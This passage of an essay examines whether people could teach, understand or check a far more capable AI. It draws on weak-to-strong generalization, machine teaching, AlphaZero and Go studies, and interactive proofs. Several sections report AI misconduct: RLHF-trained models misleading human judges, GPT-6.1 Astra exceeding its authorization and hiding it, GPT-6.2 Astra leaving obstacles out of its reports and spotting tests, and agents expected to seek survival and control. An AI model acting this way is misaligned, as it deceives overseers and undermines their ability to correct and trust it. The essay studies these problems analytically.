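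Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other, but not that he was wrong about how much room there is above Einstein. The history of board games doesn't contradict him on that. AI Impacts also warns against reading much into the differences between people. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would improve it. People's brains could vary in quality for a similar reason, since everyone carries some harmful mutations. If so, we could learn little from the variation about how hard it is to build something smarter.

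Yudkowsky and AI Impacts also measured different things. He compared brain designs, while AI Impacts compared the time engineers needed. A gap can be small on one measure and large on another, just as two runners with nearly identical bodies can finish far apart.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them. One formula might give a system an overall score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give it a very different score.

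Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations we know from people. For example, a change to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify what the photograph shows. Experiments in 2019 found that such programs respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see, even though their mistakes make them seem to have understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that they are unintelligent.

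They expect this unevenness to last, and think an AI that is superhuman in some ways and poor in others is much likelier than one that beats people at virtually everything. Such an uneven system might be better than people at physics but worse at working out what a visitor wants. No ordinary animal comparison would fit it, because a dog and its owner don't differ in that way.

We could still rank a true superintelligence above us under any weighting of the tasks that gave the few exceptions little weight. But the argument from the dog compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs more than a ranking. Suppose a dog, a person and a machine score 1, 10 and 1,000 on a memory test, and 1, 50 and 60 on a reasoning test. The machine scores highest on both, but on the memory test its lead over the person is 110 times as large as the person's lead over the dog, while on the reasoning test it is only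 about a fifth as large.

It would be sensible to give reasoning more weight, because people need it to follow an explanation. But the claim would then be about reasoning rather than intelligence, and would need its own evidence. Notes from the Circus similarly argues that anyone who ranks humans and machines should say what they are ranking.

Two minds can also have trouble understanding each other because they are different, regardless of which is more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that we find a dog's intelligence more familiar than an octopus's, and that we struggle to understand even an octopus's goals. They consider AI stranger still, since it has no body that needs food and no evolutionary history. They may overstate how strange language models are, since these models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

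### A sample of one

Even if we could measure the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it would be a single example. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees don't rule over the leopards they live alongside, though leopards are presumably less intelligent, and that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Among other animals, the smarter species doesn't regularly control the rest. Something more specific than greater intelligence must therefore explain why humans came to dominate the planet.

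The post is about power, but the objection also applies to understanding. A leopard can predict a chimpanzee well enough to hunt it. Nearly all the cases in which one species finds another's activities completely baffling involve humans, so we can't tell from them how a large difference in intelligence affects understanding in general.

Several people who replied to the post suggested that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge and pass it on, much as Vinding argues. If that is the only threshold, an AI could accumulate knowledge faster than we do but couldn't leave us behind the way we left other animals behind. Others thought AI might cross a new threshold, because a trained AI expert could be copied in minutes, whereas a human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train. We have seen only one such threshold, so nobody can say whether there is another. That uncertainty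 undermines Vinding's confidence that the leap can't happen again as much as it undermines the argument from the dog.

### The infant and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton prefers a comparison within our own species. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. The baby doesn't have to know what is wrong, because its mother works out whether it is hungry, cold or ill and helps it.

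A baby's cry conveys no more than an ant's signal might, but unlike Conitzer's ants, the baby gets the medicine it needs because its mother acts on her own understanding of what is good for it. Conitzer excluded this solution when he defined success by the ants' own concepts. But a baby that screams during a vaccination is not getting what it wants. Hinton seems willing to accept the same for humanity, since he argues, as another Fortune article reports, that people won't be able to keep control of a superintelligence anyway.

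"Control" is a strong word for a baby's influence over its mother. A baby can get her out of bed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. Dogs and honeyguides have similarly limited influence. Devoted owners often misread their dogs, so affection doesn't guarantee that the more capable side knows what the other needs.

A more basic difficulty is that babies didn't create the maternal instinct they benefit from. Mothers who ignored their young left fewer descendants, so evolution favored those who cared. An AI's success might not depend on human survival in the same way, and its designers would have to build in the instinct deliberately. *Entrepreneur* reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically.

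A maternal instinct would also have to compete with other goals. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, Hinton expects intelligent AI agents to develop goals of staying alive and gaining more control. He hopes that most caring AIs would choose to keep their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This makes sense if they care about us in the right way to begin with, but an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care would have the same reason to keep it.

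Rafizadeh, who also discusses Hinton's proposal, suspects that people who fear domination by AI are projecting human drives onto it. He argues that humans developed these drives because they evolved amid scarcity and competition, and that a machine need not share them. But maternal love also evolved, so by the same reasoning a machine need not have it.

An instinct to respond to crying can also go wrong as the anteater farms did. An AI that couldn't bear signs of human distress might learn to suppress the signs without addressing the cause, like a parent who puts in earplugs. Birds' parental instincts can also attach to the wrong creature. A young honeyguide typically kills its foster parents' chicks, and the parents keep feeding it.

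## Teaching a learner more capable than the teacher

A baby gets help from its mother without teaching her anything, but people who wanted something more specific from a superintelligence would have to teach it what they wanted. Dogs and honeyguides give few examples of animals teaching a more intelligent species, but human pupils often overtake their teachers.

### Pupils who overtake their teachers

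László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, was an unremarkable chess player who set out to raise his children as chess prodigies. He taught his three daughters at home, and two of them became grandmasters. The youngest, Judit, beat Garry Kasparov in 2002, when he was the world's top-ranked player.

Polgár gave his daughters the goal of checkmating the opponent, collected thousands of positions for them to study, and corrected their mistakes or hired stronger players to do it. Once they played better than he did, he could no longer tell them which of two good moves was better. But they could still learn from their results, since a player who keeps losing knows that something is wrong with her moves, even if her teacher can't say what. The people who trained rats to smell tuberculosis could also teach a skill they lacked, because they had the answers from a laboratory test.

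So a teacher can be much worse at a task than the pupil, as long as the pupil understands the goal and there is some way to check whether she has reached it. Chess meets both conditions, but much of what people might want from a superintelligence, such as a fairer society, is harder to define and to check. Polgár also had the same kind of brain as his daughters, which must have helped him guess what would confuse them.

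### How few examples a teacher needs

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, the computer scientists Goldman and Kearns (1991) studied mathematically how much a teacher can convey by examples alone. In their model, a helpful teacher picks the examples, and a learner uses them to work out which of many possible rules the teacher has in mind. They defined the "teaching dimension" of a set of rules as the smallest number of examples that is enough to identify any rule in the set.

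*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1. Every number below the cut-off is a "no", and every other number is a "yes". The learner knows there is a cut-off but not where it is. Suppose it is at 0.3, and the learner has to find it to within about 0.001.

- If the examples are random, the learner needs about 1,000 of them. It knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen, and with random examples that gap shrinks slowly.
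- If the learner can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs about ten answers. It asks about the middle of the remaining stretch each time, so every answer halves the stretch, and ten halvings leave 1/1,024 of the line.
- If a teacher who knows the cut-off picks the examples, two are enough. She labels 0.2995 "no" and 0.3005 "yes", and any cut-off that fits both labels is within 0.0005 of the right one.

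The teacher can specify the cut-off to within a millionth just by moving her two examples closer together. If the examples were random, the learner would need about a million.

A teacher can teach by example without being cleverer than the learner or even being able to state the rule. Zhu and his colleagues describe someone who wants software to pull certain information out of web pages. This person may recognize the information at once and be able to give good examples of it, but not know how to write the rule in a form the software could use. Native speakers who can't explain their word order could teach it in the same way.

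However, the method works only if the learner can represent the rule and the labels are correct. A learner that could only divide the line at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 would never learn a cut-off of 0.3, however good the examples were. If the teacher mistakenly labels 0.4 "no", a learner that trusts her will put the cut-off too high.

A more capable learner may need more examples, because it can think of more rules that fit them. Suppose it can also imagine a rule such as "yes only between 0.3 and 0.7". The teacher's two examples fit this rule as well as the one she meant, so she would need a third, labeling 1 as "yes". A teacher who had never thought of the other rule wouldn't know to exclude it. For some families of logical formulas, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if the teacher is perfect.

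The teacher also needs to know how the learner learns. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic results assume a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples, whereas modern machine learning systems settle on one. Zhu and his colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line through zero but deliberately shrinks its estimate, so as not to read too much into a few examples. From one example with position x and height y, it concludes:

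estimated slope = xy / (x² + λ)

The number λ controls how much the learner shrinks its estimate of the slope. Suppose the true slope is 2 and λ is 1. An honest teacher shows the learner that the line has a height of 2 at position 1, and the learner concludes that the slope is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. To make it conclude 2, she would have to claim that the height there is 4. If she doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is sure to teach the slope exactly.

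She can still learn about her pupil by asking it to predict new cases, and then adjust her examples to its answers. A pupil that knows which examples work best for it can also ask for them. In the cut-off example, a machine can ask a person for one example just below the cut-off and one just above. A superintelligence that wanted to be taught could presumably do much more of this, but people would then depend on its advice about how to teach it.

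### Learning from a weaker teacher's labels

People teaching a superintelligence would often not know the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small AI model to represent the people and a large one to represent the superintelligence.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained the large model on these flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers and called its performance there its ceiling.

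Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as a formula equivalent to this one:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student gets 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the result is 0.5, or 50 percent. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher would recover none of those points.

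Burns and his colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What happened with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense | Typically about half when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 | Nearly 80 percent when training also rewarded the student for trusting its own answers |
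| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, over 40 percent with some teachers close to the student's level | A chain of models of increasing size helped |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10 percent, and almost never above 20 percent | A chain of models didn't help |

GPT-4 could outperform its teacher because it had already learned a great deal about language. The teacher's labels mostly affected which of its abilities it used. Similarly, a tourist who speaks broken French can get a Parisian waiter to switch to French without teaching him any. This isn't teaching in Caro and Hauser's sense, because the waiter gains no new skill, but it may be enough. A superintelligence might already have a good idea of what people value, and people might only have to get it to act on that idea.

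The results for the third task, predicting which answers people prefer, are discouraging, though. The students recovered the least of the gap on this task, and it is the closest of the three to learning what people want.

### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

A student that learns from flawed labels could learn the flaws. Burns and his colleagues say that with unlimited examples, a student trained in the ordinary way should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly. In their experiments, students that were much more capable than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they picked up the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which people teaching a superintelligence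 might not have.

Later research has found the same pattern in simpler systems, which are easier to analyze. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied small neural networks mathematically. With plenty of data, the student corrected some of the teacher's labels early in training, but too much training could then make the student worse. When data was scarce, the student's success depended on exactly how much it had. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also includes a warning against training the student for too long. It adds that the teacher needs to be accurate, with confidence that matches how often it is right.

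How much a student can improve on the teacher also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher marks the spelling "accommodate" as right or wrong, and makes a random slip one time in five. A student who sees it marked 11 times and goes with the majority will be misled only about 1 percent of the time. But if the teacher believes the word has one "m", the student will learn the wrong spelling, and more marking will make her more confident in it.

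*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar difference in linear regression, a simple method of fitting data. The student can filter out much of the noise in the teacher's labels, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student does, even if the student could have learned it from correct labels.

Under the right conditions, a student can improve on its teacher by a very large margin. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simplified networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. The paper also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

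A student may not need to be more capable than its teacher to outperform it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations gave the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early end to its training. The paper considers a student with the same capacity and learning method as its teacher. If this student sees only a limited number of labels, it can't reproduce the teacher exactly, so it may leave out some of the teacher's errors. If so, a student that beats its teacher isn't always evidence about much more capable minds.

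Researchers also disagree about what happens as the gap widens. On an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered less of the gap as the teacher fell further behind. In the chess experiments by Burns and his colleagues, larger students also recovered less from a given teacher. But on the language tasks, larger students recovered more and copied fewer of the teacher's errors. These tasks show no single trend that could be extended to a superintelligence.

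A capable student could average out people's random mistakes, but people also share many biases, so their errors often point in the same direction. For example, if most people trust a confident answer more than a hesitant one, an AI that learns from their judgments will learn to sound confident.

### Learning to please the judge

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same question, and a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that this model scores highly. This method lets people teach things they can recognize but can't produce, such as a better poem than they could write.

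It also lets the chatbot succeed without doing what people want. Approval depends on what the judge believes about an answer, so the chatbot can earn it with a wrong answer that seems right. Clever Hans found a similar shortcut when he earned his rewards by watching the questioner instead of doing the sum.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. People judged a model's work from before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's error rate in judging its computer programs rose from 31.3 percent to 45.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. They also accepted, with complete confidence, more wrong arguments about a text.

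The researchers also trained models on a reward meant to reflect what they really wanted. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. Much of the problem therefore came from rewarding flawed judgments rather than from using rewards at all. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and the exact numbers would probably differ for newer ones. But the judge would still have the same weaknesses, and a more capable student might be better at finding them.

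AI judges can have weaknesses, just as human judges can. The blogger thezvi says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

People can avoid some of this by checking results instead of relying on their impressions. They can run a program on test cases the model hasn't seen, just as the Polgár sisters could find out whether a move worked by playing it. This is harder with a plan whose effects will take 30 years to appear. It may be impossible when the teacher lacks the concepts to understand the results, as in Conitzer's story of the ants and the anteater farms.

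### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

A pupil may understand a lesson perfectly and still not act on it. A teenager who comes home at two in the morning usually knows when her curfew was. If she ignored it, explaining it more clearly won't help, because the problem is her motivation rather than her understanding.

OpenAI has had trouble keeping its models within authorized limits. In early September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the results of a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and the ability to go beyond their authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while the new model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

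Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less reliable. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes exceeded its authorization and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a project without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization or telling users about its work.

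Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. A missing file and a missing permission can both stop a task, but the model should only work around the missing file. A teacher who rewards persistence may unintentionally make the model less likely to respect permissions.

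These reports don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra misunderstood its limits or understood them and broke them anyway. To find out, researchers could have the model list what it is and isn't allowed to do before it starts, then compare the list with what it does. Better explanations might solve the problem if the model got the list wrong, but probably wouldn't if it listed the limits correctly and still broke them.

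OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the new model's documents follow the user's directions more closely. OpenAI published the results of its safety tests the same day in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to thezvi's account of those results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, a model might report that it had finished an analysis without mentioning that it couldn't open half the data.

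A teacher who relies on a pupil's reports can't correct mistakes the pupil leaves out. People teaching a much more capable pupil would have to rely on such reports more, because they could follow less of the work themselves.

### From present models to a superintelligence

The mathematics of the cut-off applies to any learner that meets its conditions, including a superintelligence. The percentages from the experiments are harder to generalize, because the strongest student that Burns and his colleagues used was GPT-4, and the teachers were other AI models.

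Burns and his colleagues warn of two differences between their experiments and teaching a superintelligence that could make their results too optimistic. The first is that a superintelligence would probably know very well how people think, so it could find it easy to predict what a person would say and give that answer instead of the true one. The models in the experiments may have had no clear idea of how a smaller model thinks, which may have made its errors hard to imitate.

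The students had also read a huge amount of human writing before the experiment began. They had already seen people doing the kinds of tasks the researchers tested, so a few hints may have been enough to bring out the right ability. No one has written examples of how to do what only a superintelligence can do, so any such abilities it has could be harder for people to draw out with flawed labels.

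It would also be harder to tell whether the teaching had worked. Researchers need correct answers to calculate the performance gap recovered, both to score the student and to find its ceiling. They can withhold answers from a model and use them later to check its work, but there may be nothing to check against when no person can answer the question. Tests of behavior can also mislead, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently afterwards. According to thezvi, the system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested.

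In all these experiments, the researchers also decided what the student learned from and when its training stopped. A superintelligence might not give its teachers that much control.

The failures that come from the teacher are more likely than the percentages to carry over to a more capable student. However clever the student is, a biased label is still wrong, and people still lack the knowledge to judge an answer they can't follow. The student might work out what they meant despite their mistakes, but it would also have to want to act on that.

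People could avoid teaching across a huge gap by teaching a model only slightly more capable than themselves, which would then teach a slightly more capable one, and so on. Burns and his colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. The final student did better than one taught directly by the weakest model, especially when the gap was large. But the improvement was small in early tests on the language tasks, and there was none when the models had to predict what people prefer.

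## Learning from a teacher more capable than oneself

A superintelligence teaching people would know the answers, unlike the teachers in weak-to-strong training. But it would also have to judge what its pupils could follow, which human experts are often bad at.

### Tapping out a tune

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student in psychology at Stanford, assigned people to be tappers or listeners. Each tapper picked a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and tapped out its rhythm for a listener to identify. Before they started, the tappers expected listeners to get about half the songs right, according to the Monday Morning Memo. Listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5 percent.

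According to a University of Arizona page, a tapper hears the melody clearly in her head, while the listener hears only disconnected taps. Part of the failure was therefore due to taps carrying no pitch, and humming would have solved that part. But the tappers also overestimated their success about twentyfold. They were presumably no smarter than the listeners, but they couldn't imagine not knowing which song it was.

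A superintelligence might have the same trouble, with far more knowledge to set aside. But it could discover the problem quickly by asking its pupils what they had understood, whereas Newton's tappers made their predictions before they had seen any listener guess.

### Clever leaders and the 30-point claim

Some people think a large enough difference in intelligence makes communication fail even between humans. The best-known modern evidence comes from a 2017 study by John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton. They gave an IQ test to 379 managers from companies in 30 countries and had about eight colleagues rate how each manager led. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

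Simonton had predicted a peak like this in 1985, partly because followers may find a very clever leader's solutions hard to understand. But the colleagues rated how the managers behaved as leaders, and nobody tested whether the colleagues could understand them. A very intelligent manager might have got poor ratings for being impatient rather than for being hard to follow. A leader also has to win people over, which a teacher may not need to do if the pupil has come to learn.

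A popular, much stronger claim is that two people can't really communicate if their IQs differ by more than 30 points. It seems to go back to the psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who studied gifted children in New York. In *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, she wrote that a pattern of leadership won't form, or will break up, when leader and followers differ by more than about 30 IQ points.

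Hollingworth was describing which children other children would follow, not whether they could understand each other. She based the figure on her own observations rather than an experiment. IQ scores also meant something different then, because testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100. Between two ten-year-olds, a 30-point gap meant a difference of three years in mental age, and a ten-year-old may not want to take orders from someone who thinks like a thirteen-year-old. Modern tests instead score adults by comparing them with other adults.

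The claim is also hard to believe. On the modern IQ scale, two people picked at random differ by more than 30 points about one time in six. If such pairs couldn't communicate, people would often run into strangers, colleagues and relatives they couldn't talk to.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the ones that worry people about superintelligence. But in chess, machines have been far better than any human for years. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from only the rules, by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

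AlphaZero turns each board position into long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of its network. Schut and her colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights. They measured how strongly a concept is present in a position by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

To find useful weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered and rejected. If it preferred the first line because of some concept, that concept should usually be more present there. They therefore had a computer solve this problem, where v is the list of weights and z is the list of numbers for the position after t moves:

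minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z(best line, t) ≥ v · z(worse line, t) for every t

Suppose each position had only three numbers, and at some point the best line gave (5, 2, 7) and the worse line gave (1, 2, 9). The weights (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the condition because they score the best line 5 and the worse line 1, but the weights (0, 0, 1) would fail because they score the best line 7 and the worse line 9. Keeping the weights small pushes most of them to zero, which removes information unrelated to the concept. When AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

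This produced many candidates, including some that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. Schut and her colleagues filtered them in two ways.

The first filter was whether a concept could be taught. The researchers used as the pupil an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. The pupil learned the remaining concepts faster from positions that illustrated them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so it wasn't just getting better at chess in general.

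The second filter was novelty. The researchers checked whether they could rebuild a concept's weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

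| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance slightly exposes Black's king, so several moves later White can give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after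 it, and called a similar idea from AlphaZero "not natural".

The evidence is limited because only four people took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The lesson may also have taught the grandmasters only to look for strange moves. Schut and her colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with top players, who look for surprising moves anyway. They had ruled out a similar explanation for their AI pupil by also training it on random positions. They could run a similar check on people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

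Because of the filters, the results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers discarded almost everything and kept only what an AI pupil could learn from a few examples. Some of what they discarded may be worthless, and some may be valuable but hard to teach. If any of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, the filters would have removed it before a grandmaster saw it.

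### How people play Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for much longer, and in far greater numbers. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. A year later a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

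In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice. The professionals improved comparatively little over the first 66 years, then sharply after 2016 and 2017.

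They also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it was about 0.09 points worse.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorized what the programs did. About 60 percent of the players' moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also responded better right after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would no longer help. Memorization probably explains some of the improvement, especially in the opening, but not all of it.

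Go players seem to have learned less from watching a superhuman program than from using one, which let them try any move and see the program's reply. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of play until a free program came out in early 2017, roughly a year after Lee's defeat. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved more than older ones. Korean players who were in the army and couldn't use the program showed no significant improvement.

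The programs have changed some parts of the game much less. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. He concentrated on the first two moves, where centuries of play may have left little for a machine to correct.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. Professionals since 2016 have left more of these connections unresolved than their predecessors did, which brings them closer to the programs. The rise began around 2008, when programs were improving quickly but were still much weaker than professionals, so something other than AI probably started it, despite the paper's title. The trend peaked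 between 2016 and 2019, which fits the arrival of superhuman programs better.

Cerioli and colleagues also found that people still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but not to handle them as a machine does.

### Hard to find but easy to learn

An idea that people would hardly ever discover may still be easy for them to learn. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, designed a game to test this. Players chose ten moves through a network whose links gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, so they tended to avoid these routes. A learning program that practiced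 on 1,000 networks found the strategy in less than five minutes.

The researchers arranged 1,155 people in 30 chains of five generations. From the second generation on, each player picked a member of the previous generation to learn from, after seeing the candidates' scores. Half of the chains began with eight people, and the other half with five people and three copies of the program. Players knew that some candidates might be machines, but not which ones.

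In the chains without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In the chains that began with machines, people learned it from the machines every time, and in 9 of the 15 chains it survived to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. When asked how they had played, about 30 to 50 percent of the people in these chains described deliberately taking losses. Every network was new, so people couldn't have succeeded by repeating someone else's moves.

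The strategy can be stated in one sentence, so we can't learn from the experiment how people would cope with an idea that takes years to learn. But it suggests that people might be able to understand an idea even if nobody has ever thought of it. Brinkmann and colleagues say that a machine's discovery spreads only if people can learn it and can see that it works. They give AlphaFold as an example of one that hasn't spread this way. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person, and biologists use its predictions, but they haven't yet gained a new intuition from it about how proteins fold.

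### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for what AlphaZero was doing. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, proposed inventing such words. They argued that human vocabulary developed for human purposes and may divide things up differently than a machine does. People might learn a new word for a machine's concept as they learn any other word, by seeing it used.

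As a first test, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. Later that year, with Oyvind Tafjord, they asked models to explain such words. To create each word, they adjusted only the list of numbers that represented it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the word produced the behavior they wanted. To check the model's explanation, they put it into a request in place of the word and looked at whether the model behaved the same way.

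Some of the explanations would have baffled a person. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant answering in a single sentence. The model had evidently linked the two, because asking for a "lack" answer did produce a short one.

These experiments mostly used concepts that people already had, such as a short answer. They showed that people can teach a model a new word and that the model can say something useful about it. They didn't test whether people could learn a concept that only the machine had.

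In a second proposal, from 2025, Kim, Hewitt, Tafjord and two colleagues argued that models should teach their users. In a long conversation, the model would work out what the user already knew and choose its explanations accordingly, as a good tutor does. This might avoid the tappers' mistake, but they didn't test the idea. They also warned that the method was less suitable when a model might be deceptive, because the user would be relying on the model's account of itself.

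*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their moves in English, and suggests that this might help people learn faster. A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model chose the move. Researchers could test whether the explanations help by comparing players who get them with players who see only the moves.

### Checking without understanding

Sometimes people need to know only whether a claim is true. Imagine a colour-blind man holding two balls that look the same to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green. He can test her claim without seeing the difference himself.

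He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back and secretly tosses a coin. He swaps the balls only if it lands heads, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls have different colours, she will always know. If they are identical, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time.

A cheat therefore has a one in two chance of surviving one round and a one in four chance of surviving two. Her chance of surviving 20 rounds is

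(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still has no idea what red looks like. He also can't be sure that the difference is one of colour, because his friend might have noticed a scratch.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a checker with little computing power can question a prover with unlimited power and reliably find out whether its claim is true. This works for any claim that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could eventually settle, even if that would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, a prover could convince the checker that the first player can force a win from some position in the board game Hex, even on a board so large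 that nobody could ever go through all the possible games.

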